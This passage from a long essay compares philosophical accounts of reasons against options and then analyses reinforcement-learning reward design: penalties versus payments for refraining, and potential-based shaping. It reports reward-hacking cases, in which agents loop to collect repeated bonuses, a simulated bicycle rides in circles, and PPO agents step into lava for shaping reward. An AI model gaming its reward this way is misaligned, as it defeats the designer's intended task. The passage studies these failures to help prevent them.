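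The restriction to optimal alternatives avoids the lunch problem only when B is a worse choice than C, as it normally is, so that A's crowding gives B no support. Which alternative is optimal depends on all the reasons, including the food as well as the queues. If B's food were good enough to make B the best alternative despite its queue, the principle would make A's crowding a reason for B.

Schmidt avoids this by denying that A's crowding is a non-derivative reason. The diner's underlying reason, he thinks, is against going to crowded restaurants in general:

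1. There is a non-derivative reason against going to a crowded restaurant.
2. By the reduction, this is a reason for not going to a crowded restaurant.
3. Going to C is the only way to do that, so it is a reason for going to C.
4. By Schmidt's first principle, the reason for going to C provides reasons against going to A and against going to B.

This is similar to the stricter kind of transmission principle, on which your friend's birthday is a reason for the chocolate cake but not the walnut cake. It starts from what the diner is trying to avoid, so B never gets any support. But it treats A and B alike, and for B to be worse than A, the diner would need a further reason against going to *very* crowded restaurants.

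### Do reasons for one option count against the others?

Kiesewetter (2018), in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, discusses a principle closely related to Schmidt's first. On this version, if you have a reason for one option, you have an equally strong reason against any option incompatible with it. For example, if Radiohead and Portishead are playing on the same evening, your reason to see either band is an equally strong reason against seeing the other. The philosopher Stephen White had raised two counterexamples to this principle.

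In one of them, you have several equally good ways to achieve something, and one way rules out all the others. Suppose you want to tell a friend about a party, and texting, emailing, phoning or driving to their house would all work equally well. You could combine the first three, but if you drive you won't have time for any of them. By the principle, your reasons to text, to email and to phone are three reasons against driving, while the only such reason against texting is your reason to drive. So you shouldn't drive, which is absurd.

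Kiesewetter replies that reasons from the same source can't be added together. If Anthony needs Bea's help with a bookshelf, Bea has a reason to postpone her shopping. The fact that *someone* needs her help is also a reason to postpone it, but the two together are no stronger than either alone. Similarly, the three reasons against driving all come from the reason to tell your friend about the party, so they count as one.

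But Kiesewetter sees a remaining problem. If you can buy a concert ticket at either of two counters, buying at counter A stops you from buying at counter B, but that is clearly no reason against using counter A. He therefore limits the principle to reasons that you can't ignore without some loss, and you lose nothing by ignoring your reason to go to counter B if you use counter A. Schmidt's principle also gets this case right, because it covers only non-derivative reasons, and your reason to go to counter B derives from your reason to see the concert.

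*Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (2024), a later draft by Kiesewetter, gives an example that is a problem for theories that weigh the reasons for an option only against the reasons against it. Suppose you can collect your ticket at counter A or counter B. You have a reason to go to each and no reason not to, so such a theory implies both that you ought to go to A and that you ought to go to B. In fact, either is fine. Kiesewetter says that to explain this we have to compare the reasons for one counter with the reasons for the other, which Tucker does from the start.

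White's other case is about a doctor who can treat only one of two patients. She has more reason to treat the first, who needs help more urgently, but she isn't going to. The principle gives her a decisive reason not to treat the second, other things being equal. Yet if she turned the second patient away because of the first, and then treated neither, nobody would accept that as a justification. Kiesewetter replies that if the doctor knows she won't treat the first patient, she can't be turning the second away *for that reason*, since this would require intending to treat the first.

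His reply explains why her excuse fails. But the reason against treating the second patient remains, and it is useful only if the doctor then treats the first. If she gives it weight and then does nothing, the result is worse than if she had ignored it. The designer who penalised only A had the same problem, because the penalty removed one option without making the agent go to C.

### Arridge's objections

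Arridge accepts that what we ought to do depends on the balance of reasons, but he thinks that reasons against an option have negative weight and aren't reasons for anything else. He argues that Schmidt has only postponed the Which Alternatives question. In step 4 above, the diner gets a derived reason against A. Under the reduction, this is just a reason for not going to A, which means a reason for going to B or C. It can't plausibly be a reason for B, so we need to know why it supports one way of avoiding A and not the other.

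Schmidt could answer that a derived reason doesn't give rise to further reasons, since both of his principles start from non-derivative reasons. The derived reason for not going to A would then support neither B nor C in particular. This blocks the step to B, but it also means that the derived reason adds very little to the choice among the three restaurants, because the original reason for C already explains why C is best.

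If the derived reason does support C, Arridge objects instead that Schmidt's principles generate too many reasons. The reason for C provides a reason against A, which is just a reason for C, so the reason for C has provided another reason for C. Nobody thinks that C gains an additional reason in this way.

If Kiesewetter is right that reasons from one source don't add up, the extra reason makes C no more attractive, and the diner still makes the right choice. The two descriptions can then still give the same verdict. But the extra reason is a problem for the claim that a reason against A *is* a reason for an alternative, because if that were true, we should be able to list the reasons for C without counting the same one twice.

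In Arridge's most vivid example, you are sitting in a park and have most reason to buy an ice cream, but you could also murder a stranger. By Schmidt's first principle, your reasons for buying the ice cream provide reasons against the murder. If the ice cream van closes, you lose those reasons, so the case against the murder gets a little weaker. The rule against adding reasons from one source doesn't prevent this, because the appeal of ice cream and the stranger's life are separate sources.

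Schmidt could say that the change is tiny compared with the other reasons against murder, but many people will think there should be no change at all. Tucker has an easier answer, because on his view the ice cream counts against the murder only when we compare the murder with buying an ice cream. When we compare it with lying in the sun, the ice cream is irrelevant, and the murder loses by exactly as much as it did before the van closed.

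### Schmidt's newer version

In *Reasons First, Deontic Logic Second*, a talk from September 2025, Schmidt keeps the reduction but uses different principles. Suppose A and B are now two people in great distress, and you can help only A, only B, or both. Schmidt thinks there is a non-derivative reason for helping A and another for helping B. On his new inward principle, a non-derivative reason for doing something provides an equally weighty reason for *each way* of doing it. Helping both is a way of helping A and also a way of helping B, so both reasons support it. If each reason has weight 5 and reasons from different sources add up, helping both gets 10 and the other options get 5 each, so you ought to help both.

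On an outward principle, by contrast, a reason for doing something is also a reason for doing anything more general that you would thereby do. In a variant of the case, one option helps only A, another helps only B, and the last helps nobody. You ought to help at least one of them, though you needn't help A in particular. The outward principle explains this because the reason to help A is also a reason to help one or the other, and so is the reason to help B.

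Schmidt argues that a theory that only adds up the non-derivative reasons for and against each option can't explain these cases, because the specific options in the first case and "one or the other" in the second have no non-derivative reasons of their own. One could object that "this would help A" is itself a non-derivative reason for an option that helps A, though this reply is less convincing for "one or the other".

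The inward principle is not restricted to optimal options. If we start with a non-derivative reason for not going to restaurant A, the principle supports every way of not going there, including going to restaurant B, as did the simple principle that Snedegar rejected. If we start with a reason for not going to a crowded restaurant, it supports only going to C. So the defence again depends on treating A's crowding as an instance of something more general.

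Schmidt acknowledges that the two new principles together have an odd consequence. In the first distress case, the reason to help A supports the option that helps only A. It also supports the option that helps both, and choosing that option is a way of not choosing the one that helps only A. So the same reason supports both choosing an option and not choosing it. He thinks we can make this less implausible, and that any theory of this general kind will have to accept it. Arridge would presumably see it as more evidence that there are too many reasons.

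### What Tucker and Snedegar disagree about

Kiesewetter doubts that the Which Alternatives question is an objection to the reduction. It isn't obvious how either a reason against going to restaurant A or a reason for not going there bears on a choice among several restaurants, so this can hardly show that they are different reasons. He thinks showing that would take an independently plausible theory of how reasons against work that rules out the reduction, and he finds Snedegar's theory too controversial for that. This seems a fair reply to the objection, although Kiesewetter assumes the reduction in that draft and doesn't argue for it at length.

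Tucker and Snedegar agree more than one might expect. Tucker notes that Snedegar defended similar ideas about pairwise comparisons in a 2017 book and also thinks reasons are differences between options. On that view, both can deny that A's crowding is a reason for B.

Their dispute is mainly about what a theory of reasons should explain. Tucker wants to explain why options are permissible, impermissible or required. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the diner comparing A with C calls the wait a reason against A or a reason for C. Snedegar also wants the theory to fit ordinary claims about reasons, such as the claim that the burns count against saving both children but not in favor of saving only one. Tucker explains such claims by what is worth mentioning.

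Snedegar could still be right on Tucker's terms. Tucker thinks a reason can *commend* an option as well as justify or require it. A reason commends an option when it makes it better than another, even when both are permissible. Liv's jump is better than staying safe in this sense. Tucker takes no stand on whether a reason that commends one option always counts against an alternative in the same way. But when people ask whether there is anything to be said for going to B, they often seem to be asking what commends it. Someone could accept Tucker's whole account of permissibility and answer that A's queue doesn't commend B.

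## If reasons against are not reasons for alternatives, what are they?

If restaurant A's queue counts against A without being a reason to go anywhere else, we still need to explain what it means to count against an option. Snedegar, Patricia Greenspan and Arridge each offer an explanation. They disagree about how much reasons against differ from reasons for, and they give different answers when every restaurant has a queue.

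### Doing worse than some alternative

Snedegar starts with objectives, the desires or values that reasons depend on. Many theories treat serving an objective as all or nothing, so that an action either promotes the objective, in which case there is a reason for it, or doesn't. But, as with the vegetable lasagna, the alternative can make a difference. The wish to get in shape is a reason to cycle to work rather than drive, but it seems to count *against* cycling when the alternative is jogging, although cycling improves your fitness either way. Snedegar therefore defines both kinds of reason by comparison:

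- A fact is a reason for an option when it helps to explain why the option serves some objective better than *all* of the alternatives.
- A fact is a reason against an option when it helps to explain why the option serves some objective less well than *some* alternative.

A reason for an option explains why it meets some aim better than every alternative, while a reason against it only has to explain why it does worse than at least one. Suppose A is crowded and the only alternatives, B and C, are both empty. A's crowding explains why A is worse than B and C for avoiding a wait, so it is a reason against A. But B and C are equally good for avoiding a wait, so that aim gives no reason for either. A's crowding is therefore a reason against A without being a reason for B or C, which the reduction rules out.

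The account also avoids the conflict between Snedegar's three criteria. When B is more crowded than A, B does worst at avoiding a wait, so A's crowding can't be a reason for B. A's crowding still counts against A alone, because it doesn't explain why B does badly. The wish to avoid a wait also counts against B, but because of B's own queue. The conflict arose from the assumption that a fact can count against A only by supporting something else, and Snedegar drops that assumption.

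Snedegar can still accept that many reasons against one option are also reasons for another. If C is the only empty restaurant, A's crowding helps to explain why C beats all its rivals, so it is a reason for C as well as a reason against A. But someone who added up both reasons would be counting the crowding twice. Snedegar sees this problem in the case of the two buttons, each of which gets you $100, though the second also gives you a shock. He allows that the shock is in some sense a reason to press button 1 instead, but he thinks this reason derives from the one against button 2 and shouldn't add any weight. He leaves open how a full theory would avoid counting both.

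Snedegar thinks the most serious objection to his account concerns ties. If B and C are both empty, most people would say that the diner has a reason to go to B and a reason to go to C, but on his account the diner has neither. He replies that the objective still gives a reason against A and none against B or C. It also favours each of B, C and "B or C" when A is the only alternative. He doesn't expect this to satisfy everyone.

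The reply shows that the account ranks the restaurants correctly. But suppose C is the only empty restaurant in town and an equally empty one opens next door. On this account, the diner loses the reason to eat at C, though nothing about C has changed. The view that a reason against one option supports every alternative has the opposite problem, because it implies that the diner gains fifty more reasons to eat at C when fifty crowded restaurants open.

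Snedegar could require only that an option do at least as well as any other. Then B and C would each have a reason in their favour, but so would both buttons, since each is as good a way as any of getting the $100. Snedegar prefers to say that the money is no reason to press either button, because you will get it whatever you do. You couldn't justify pressing button 1 instead of button 2 by mentioning the $100. Only the shock is left to consider. It rules out button 2, so you have to press button 1 because no other option remains. This is a good result, and it explains why he accepts the odd result about ties.

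### Criticism and its answers

Greenspan holds that reasons against an option ground criticism of it, while reasons for an option answer criticism. The queue at A is grounds for criticizing the choice to go there, and A's good cooking may answer that criticism. On this view, being rational means avoiding serious criticism or having an answer to it, not doing whatever your reasons support most strongly. So only reasons against can make an option required, by ruling out all the others. A reason for an option makes it eligible, but you can turn the option down without being irrational.

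Metz (2018), in *Reasons and Oughts*, discusses an example from Greenspan's university. An administrator tried to get academics to serve on committees by pointing out that they might gain power. Greenspan agreed that this was a reason for her to serve, but she thought she could rationally decline. If she instead needed some power to stop others from introducing policies that would damage her academic work, there would be a serious reason against *failing* to serve, and refusing would seem irrational.

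The asymmetry lets Greenspan keep two attractive claims that seem to conflict, that requirements are based on reasons and that reasons don't compel anyone. Requirements come from reasons against an action, while reasons for an action don't compel anyone to take it.

As Snedegar points out, it also blocks the reduction in both directions, because a reason against one option need not be a reason for another, and a reason for one option need not be a reason against another. If the blue shirt is boring, that is a criticism of it, but it needn't answer any criticism of the red one. If the blue shirt fits well, that may answer the complaint that it is boring, but it isn't a criticism of the red one.

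The committee example shows that reasons can have two kinds of force, but it is less clear that these match the distinction between for and against. A defender of the reduction could say that both considerations are reasons for serving, and that the attraction of power has only justifying weight while the threat to her work has requiring weight. Gert, who drew the distinction between justifying and requiring, allows reasons for and reasons against to play either role. Snedegar explains that, on Gert's view, sometimes the reason for an option requires and the reason against it justifies. Greenspan therefore needs a further argument that requiring force always belongs to reasons against.

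Snedegar calls Greenspan's view a more radical departure than his own from the picture of weighing reasons on a scale. On his account, reasons for and against both explain how well an option serves an objective compared with its alternatives, so it is easy to see why people would mistake one for the other. They also still compete, so talk of weight is roughly correct. On Greenspan's account, reasons against an option ground criticisms of it and reasons for it answer them, which are much less similar roles, and she doesn't think that reasons compete by weight at all.

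Her view does not easily determine which option is best. Suppose the food answers a complaint about crowding whenever it outweighs the crowding. Then all three restaurants in the lunch example are permissible, and the view doesn't rank them. But C seems best, since its food outweighs its crowding by the most.

Snedegar objects that this leaves out what you *ought* to do, as opposed to what you have to do. We can tell someone "you really ought to help, though of course you don't have to". What you ought to do is closely connected to what is best, and finding out what is best requires comparing the options. Criticising and defending an option doesn't by itself involve that comparison.

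Metz (2019), in *How to be a deontic buck-passer*, raises a different problem, which is that many reasons for an option don't seem to be answers to anything. If one whisky tastes better than another, you have a stronger reason to drink it. The better taste may also be a good defence if someone questions your choice, but only because the whisky is better. Similarly, a sunny day is a reason to go for a walk even if nobody would criticise you for going.

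Metz keeps the asymmetry but explains it by the attitudes people can appropriately take. If you do something despite an undefeated reason against it, other people may appropriately hold it against you. If you fail to do something you had an undefeated reason *for*, at most you should regret it yourself. For example, your piano teacher can be disappointed that you didn't practise, but can criticise you only if there was a further reason, such as a promise to practise. Metz offers this as a way to tell the two kinds of reason apart, not as a definition of either.

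This works well for promises but less well for choosing a restaurant. A diner who waits an hour at B when C is empty has acted against a reason, but it is hard to see why anyone else should blame them. Many ordinary reasons against an option concern only the person choosing, and in those cases regret seems the right reaction to both kinds of mistake.

### Negative weight

Arridge's proposal, which appeared in the journal *Ethics* in July 2025, is simpler. In his *Vector View*, there is only one reason relation, and its weight can be positive or negative. A vector has a direction as well as a size, and Arridge thinks the same is true of reasons. We can write a reason as

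R(p, w, S, X)

which means that the fact p is a reason of weight w for person S to do X. If w is positive, p is a reason for X, and if w is negative, p is a reason against X. A's crowding might be a reason of weight −4 for the diner to go to A. No other restaurant comes into it, so the Which Alternatives question doesn't arise. In terms of the balance, Arridge ties a balloon to A's pan and leaves the other pans alone.

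But surely A's queue does something for C. Arridge agrees that it can push C towards being permissible, but denies that it must be a reason for C in order to do so. Other facts affect what we should do without being reasons for it, such as the fact that someone forced you to make a promise. A's queue helps C because of how the totals for different options compete:

You ought to choose an option if and only if your reasons for and against it, taken together, are weightier than your reasons for and against each incompatible alternative.

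An option is impermissible if and only if some incompatible alternative has a weightier set of reasons. Arridge adds positive and negative numbers to illustrate this, but he isn't committed to reasons always combining by addition.

The principle handles both cases that led Schmidt to say that reasons for one option generate reasons bearing on others. The table shows the lunch example and these two cases, in which each reason has a weight of 3.

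| Case | Option | For | Against | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne's Choice | Stay at home | 3 | 0 | 3 | Ought to choose |
| | Walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | Impermissible |
| | Bike ride | 0 | 0 | 0 | Impermissible |
| Dining Decision | Soup | 3 | −3 | 0 | Optional |
| | Salad | 0 | 0 | 0 | Optional |
| | Salami | 0 | 0 | 0 | Optional |
| Lunch | A | 12 | −4 | 8 | Impermissible |
| | B | 11 | −8 | 3 | Impermissible |
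| | C | 10 | 0 | 10 | Ought to choose |

Anne ought to stay at home because 3 is more than 0, and we don't need to turn her promise into a reason against walking. Belinda's reasons for and against the soup cancel out, so she can order anything. The lunch totals are the same as the rewards the designer got by penalising crowding at both A and B, because a reward function also gives each action its own number, which may be negative.

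Snedegar gives nearly the same rule as Arridge for what you ought to do, but a different one for what is permissible. An option is permissible when the reasons for it are at least as weighty as the reasons against it. So A, with a total of 8, would be permissible even though the diner ought to go to C. Snedegar's rule therefore allows some choices that are worse than the best, and Arridge's doesn't. Schmidt would object to both rules with his cases of the two people in distress.

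In another of Arridge's cases, Belinda can order the turnip, the trout or the terrine. All three are equally bland, so she has no reason for any of them, but the trout and the terrine contain animal products, which is a reason against each. The turnip has a total of 0 and the others have negative totals, so she ought to order the turnip. But she has no reason for ordering it, and it seems odd that she could do what she ought to do without any good basis for doing it.

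Arridge suggests that the fact that Belinda ought to order the turnip is itself a reason to order it. This gives her a basis for the choice, but only after we have decided what she ought to do. If asked why she chose the turnip, Belinda would more naturally say "the other dishes have animal products in them". On the reduction, this is a reason for the turnip. Snedegar can also accept her answer, because the turnip is better than both alternatives at avoiding animal products. But if the kitchen added an equally bland parsnip, his account would leave Belinda without a reason for either vegetable, and he would be in the same position as Arridge.

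The Vector View implies that a reason against doing something is different from a reason for not doing it, even when those are the only two options. Metz argues for this independently. Suppose a drug is addictive and refusing it would show your resolve. The first fact is about taking the drug and counts against taking it, while the second is about refusing it and counts for refusing. If the reduction were true, both facts would be reasons for refusing, which Metz doubts.

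Metz also considers someone who will be bored if they refuse the drug, and finds it bizarre to call this a reason for taking it. But people take drugs to relieve boredom, and many would give that as their reason. These examples show that we can say which option a reason is about, but not that a reason against one of two options fails to be a reason for the other. Tucker, who separates local from remote reasons, already accepts that it matters where a reason comes from.

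### When every restaurant has a queue

Suppose C now has a short queue, while A is still crowded and B is still very crowded. Arridge uses this case against Schmidt, who traced the reasons against A and B back to a reason for going somewhere uncrowded. Now that nowhere is uncrowded, that reason is gone, so on Schmidt's account A's crowding seems not to count against A, even though the queue there is as long and unpleasant as before.

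Schmidt could say that the underlying reason is to wait as little as possible. Going to C is the only way to do that, so his explanation would work again. But this reason is already comparative, which brings him closer to Snedegar's view.

Leave out the food, and let C's queue have a weight of 1.

| | A (crowded) | B (very crowded) | C (short queue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snedegar | Reason against | Reason against | Reason for, none against |
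| Greenspan | Open to criticism | Open to criticism | Depends on whether an unavoidable queue is a fair criticism |
| Arridge | −4 | −8 | −1 |

On Snedegar's account, the wish to avoid a wait gives a reason for C and none against it, because C avoids a wait better than either alternative. On the Vector View, the queue counts against C and nothing counts in C's favour, but C is still the best option because its total of −1 is the highest.

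Arridge's view might seem natural here, since a diner standing in line at C would probably call the queue a drawback. Snedegar can reply that the diner is thinking of a restaurant with no queue, which isn't one of the options.

Greenspan's view is clear about A and B, because a critic can point to C. If C's queue is also a fair criticism, and C has no good food to answer it, then all three restaurants are impermissible unless being the least bad option counts as an answer. Snedegar raises the same possibility for his own permissibility rule, and mentions that one could treat being the least bad option as a decisive reason.

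He may need to, because his account can produce reasons against every option without a reason for any. Suppose A is crowded, B is expensive and C is far away, but the restaurants are otherwise alike. A is worse than the others at avoiding a wait, B at saving money and C at saving time on the walk, so there is a reason against each. But on each of these measures the other two tie for first place, so there is no reason for any of them. By Snedegar's rule, the diner may not go to any of them, although each has only one ordinary drawback. Arridge's principle avoids this, because an option with a negative total is impermissible only if another option has a higher total. If the three drawbacks are equally serious, the diner may go to any of the three.

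When the restaurants differ only in the length of their queues, the diner should choose C on both Snedegar's and Arridge's accounts. Whether C's queue counts against C matters only if another option becomes available. Suppose the diner learns that leaving without lunch is possible. Leaving involves no wait, so on Snedegar's account the queue at C becomes a reason against C. On the Vector View, the queue was already a reason against C, and its weight is still −1.

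If we also suppose that C's food is worth only 0.5, C's total is −0.5. Leaving has a total of 0 if nothing counts for or against it, so the diner ought to leave. On the Vector View, C's negative total already showed that it was worse than an option with nothing for or against it, so it was worth looking for an option besides the three restaurants. On Snedegar's account, the diner has to add leaving to the options and work out the reasons again. The negative sign makes no difference as long as the diner must choose a restaurant, since adding 10 to all three totals would not change their order. But if leaving were an option and stayed at 0, C's new total of 9.5 would mean that the diner ought to eat there.

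## When is a penalty exactly equivalent to rewards for the alternatives?

Adding the same amount to the reward for every option changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. So in a single choice among actions with numerical rewards, penalizing one action is equivalent to rewarding each of the others by the same amount. Suppose three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, and a designer wants to discourage the first. A penalty of 2 on the first gives (3, 4, 1). An extra reward of 2 for each of the others gives (5, 6, 3). Every number in the second list is 2 higher than in the first, so the gaps are the same, and the second action is best either way.

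The argument holds for a penalty of any size and for any number of actions. It also holds if some actions become unavailable. Without the second action, for example, the first beats the third by 2 under both schemes. But every alternative has to receive the reward, including the third action, which the designer did not want to encourage.

The penalty and the payments can also have the same effect on an agent that chooses at random but favours better actions. A common rule for such agents gives each action a weight of e raised to the power of its reward. This rule depends only on the gaps between rewards, so under either scheme the agent takes the three actions about 26%, 70.5% and 3.5% of the time. The results differ under a rule based on the ratios between rewards, such as the matching law. The shares would then be 37.5%, 50% and 12.5% with the penalty, and about 36%, 43% and 21% with the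 payments.

### Paying the agent to refrain

In most tasks, the agent's current choice affects which choices it faces later. Suppose a tempting action a is available in state s. The designer can subtract p from the reward whenever the agent takes a in s, or add p whenever the agent takes any other action there.

When the agent takes a in s, the penalty scheme gives p less than the original reward and the payment scheme gives the original reward, so they differ by p. When the agent takes another action in s, the penalty scheme gives the original reward and the payment scheme gives p more, so they differ by p again. In all other states the schemes are identical. The payment scheme is therefore the penalty scheme plus a bonus of p for each visit to s, whatever the agent does there. If the agent is in s at steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, then

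return with payments = return with penalty + p × (γ^t₁ + γ^t₂ + γ^t₃ + …)

In a single choice, every policy visits s once, so the last term is the same for all of them. Over many steps, an agent may be able to increase that term by visiting s more often. If it is rewarded for not taking the penalized action, it has an incentive to return to s and collect the reward again.

Here is a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent starts in s. The tempting action gives 5 and ends the episode, and an exit gives 4 and also ends it. The agent can also take a detour, which gives nothing and leads back to s two steps later. With a penalty of 2 on the tempting action, that action returns 3, the exit returns 4 and looping forever returns 0, so the agent leaves. With a payment of 2 for the other actions, leaving returns 2 + 4 = 6, but looping forever returns

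2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

so the agent never leaves.

A smaller reward doesn't help. Leaving is better than the tempting action only if the reward is more than 1, but looping is better than leaving once the reward is more than about 0.94. So no reward makes leaving the best option, whereas any penalty above 1 does. Similarly, if a city paid people each time they walked past restaurant A without going in, some of them would walk round the block all day to collect the money.

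The designer could give the reward only on the first visit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which path the agent prefers. In the example, a one-time reward would stop the loop, but an agent that started somewhere else might detour to s for the reward of 2.

### Charging for the return

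A better solution is to charge the agent for coming back. It is a special case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved about *shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

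γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With some conditions on how episodes end, every policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

The agent gets γΦ(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) on leaving it, so the two cancel. The same happens at each later state until the last, s_T, so the total after T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the first term vanishes, the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent did.

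Now let Φ(s) be −2 and every other potential be 0. A step out of s earns 0 − (−2) = 2, which is the visit bonus. A step into s earns 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. This deduction is slightly smaller than 2 because it comes one step before the agent gets the 2 back. So a designer who prefers rewards to a penalty can keep the rewards and deduct 1.8 for each return to s.

| Scheme | Tempting action | Exit | Loop forever | Best |
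|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5 | 4 | 0 | Tempting action |
| Penalty of 2 on the tempting action | 3 | 4 | 0 | Exit |
| Payment of 2 for the other actions | 5 | 6 | 10.5 | Loop |
| The same payment, with a charge of 1.8 for each return | 5 | 6 | 2 | Exit |

The looping agent receives 2 at the start, and after that each deduction cancels the next reward. The last row is 2 higher than the penalty row in every column, just as (5, 6, 3) is 2 higher than (3, 4, 1).

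This is true in general. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, sets out the proof using *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to the Q-value of every action in a state s. Once we include each action's later consequences, the agent therefore again faces a single choice in which every option has gained the same amount. Klassen adds that the returns of any fixed policy shift in the same way, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

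### What can go wrong with the charge

The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) must not depend on what the agent does. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual rule, due to Grześ, that every terminal state should have a potential of zero. If the designer instead gave the state behind the exit a potential of −3, leaving would return 4 + 2 − 2.7 = 3.3. The tempting action returns 5, so the agent would take it.

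The charge also has to match the agent's discount factor. Suppose the designer charges 1.8, which is right for a factor of 0.9, but the agent uses 0.99. A reward of 2 one step later is now worth 1.98, so each return to s gains the agent 0.18. Looping forever then returns about 10.9, compared with 6 for leaving. The study of rewards written by language models says that its generated rewards don't enforce this correction and therefore aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

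If the designer changes the payment during training, the charge must match the payment the agent will receive on leaving. If the payment rises from 2 to 3 just after the agent enters s, the charge should have been 2.7. Bahrpeyma reports a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that the terms still cancel if each arrival uses the new potential and each departure uses the potential in force at that time. But many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again. If the program updates the potential for the arrival in a stored step but keeps the old one for the departure, the terms no longer cancel.

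Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies, unless the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma cautions that this means only that no other kind is safe in every environment. A plain reward for refraining is still safe if the agent passes through s once, at a fixed time, and can't go back.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of this kind predates the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that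 led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each trip forward and back then gains 1, so an agent that repeats it long enough collects more than the 100 at the goal. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to each reward, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. The round trip then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

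*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports the same failure with PPO, a widely used modern learning algorithm. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal, and could see only the squares around it. In one condition, it received a bonus for each step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and doing this forever has a discounted value of about 2, roughly comparable to reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every test. When the experimenters put the same distances into a potential, only 3 of 20 runs failed to learn.

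The bicycle and the agent in the loop both earned rewards for something they could undo and do again. In each case, the designer needed to penalize undoing it.

### Which changes make no difference?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which changes to a reward function make no difference. The answer depends on what we want to keep the same. If we care only about the set of optimal policies, the best actions in each state must remain the best, but the designer can make the others worse by any amount. In the single choice, a reward of 2 for the second action alone gives (5, 6, 1), and a penalty of 50 on the first gives (−45, 4, 1). An agent that always picks the best action would make the same choice in both cases as under the penalty of 2.

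Rewarding a single alternative may be good enough for an agent that never makes mistakes, but an agent that sometimes picks worse actions will behave as it would under the penalty only if every alternative gains equally. Skalse and colleagues considered agents that choose at random with exponential weights, like the one above, but based on the long-run value of each action. Only two kinds of change to the rewards leave all of these agents' choice probabilities unchanged. One is potential-based shaping, and the other moves rewards between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. A reward for the second action alone is neither, and it would cut the probability of the third action from 3.5% to 0.5%.

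The second kind of change is less reliable than the first. Suppose restaurant A has a queue on half of all days. A penalty of 2 for going to A and a penalty of 4 for finding a queue there both reduce the agent's reward by 2 on average. But if A becomes popular and has a queue nine days out of ten, the second penalty averages 3.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change, two reward functions that used to give the same average rewards can become completely different wherever those effects changed.

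Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its terms cancel along any path. A plain reward for refraining is still affected. In a building where the agent passes s once and can't return, the reward and the penalty are equivalent. If someone later opens a door that leads back to s, they stop being equivalent, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

People can also compare whole paths instead of policies, for example when they rate recordings of an agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that the potential must then be the same at every possible starting state. If some episodes start in s and others elsewhere, the potential of −2 adds 2 to the returns of paths that start in s and nothing to the rest. The agent can't choose where it starts, so this doesn't change what it should do, but it would mislead someone who ranked the recordings by their returns.

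### Different training, same optimum

These results concern which policies are best, but an agent in training may take a long time to find them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for simple learners that keep a table of Q-values, a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. In the loop example, an agent with the payments and the charge whose estimates start at zero therefore learns just like a penalised agent whose estimates for every action in s start at −2. Bahrpeyma cautions that the result doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on how high the values are as well as on the gaps between them.

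The effects can be much larger with a neural network. In half of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, a line of lava with one gap lay between the agent and the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start, but it was set to 0 wherever an episode ended, even in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore raised the potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earned the agent about 0.5 immediately, while the best step forward earned about 0.12.

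Lava was never the best choice over a whole episode, because reaching the goal cancelled the same debt and earned the task reward too. Early in training, though, the agent had not yet learned this. With the wider of the two views Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. When the potential used the length of the shortest safe path instead of the straight-line distance, early deaths rose only to 29%, and the agents learned the task faster than without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death figures as exploratory, but they had predicted the increase from the terminal rule.

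### Can rewards replace the penalty completely?

The payments with a charge are equivalent to the original penalty, but the charge is itself a penalty. Someone who accepts the reduction might want to remove the charge too.

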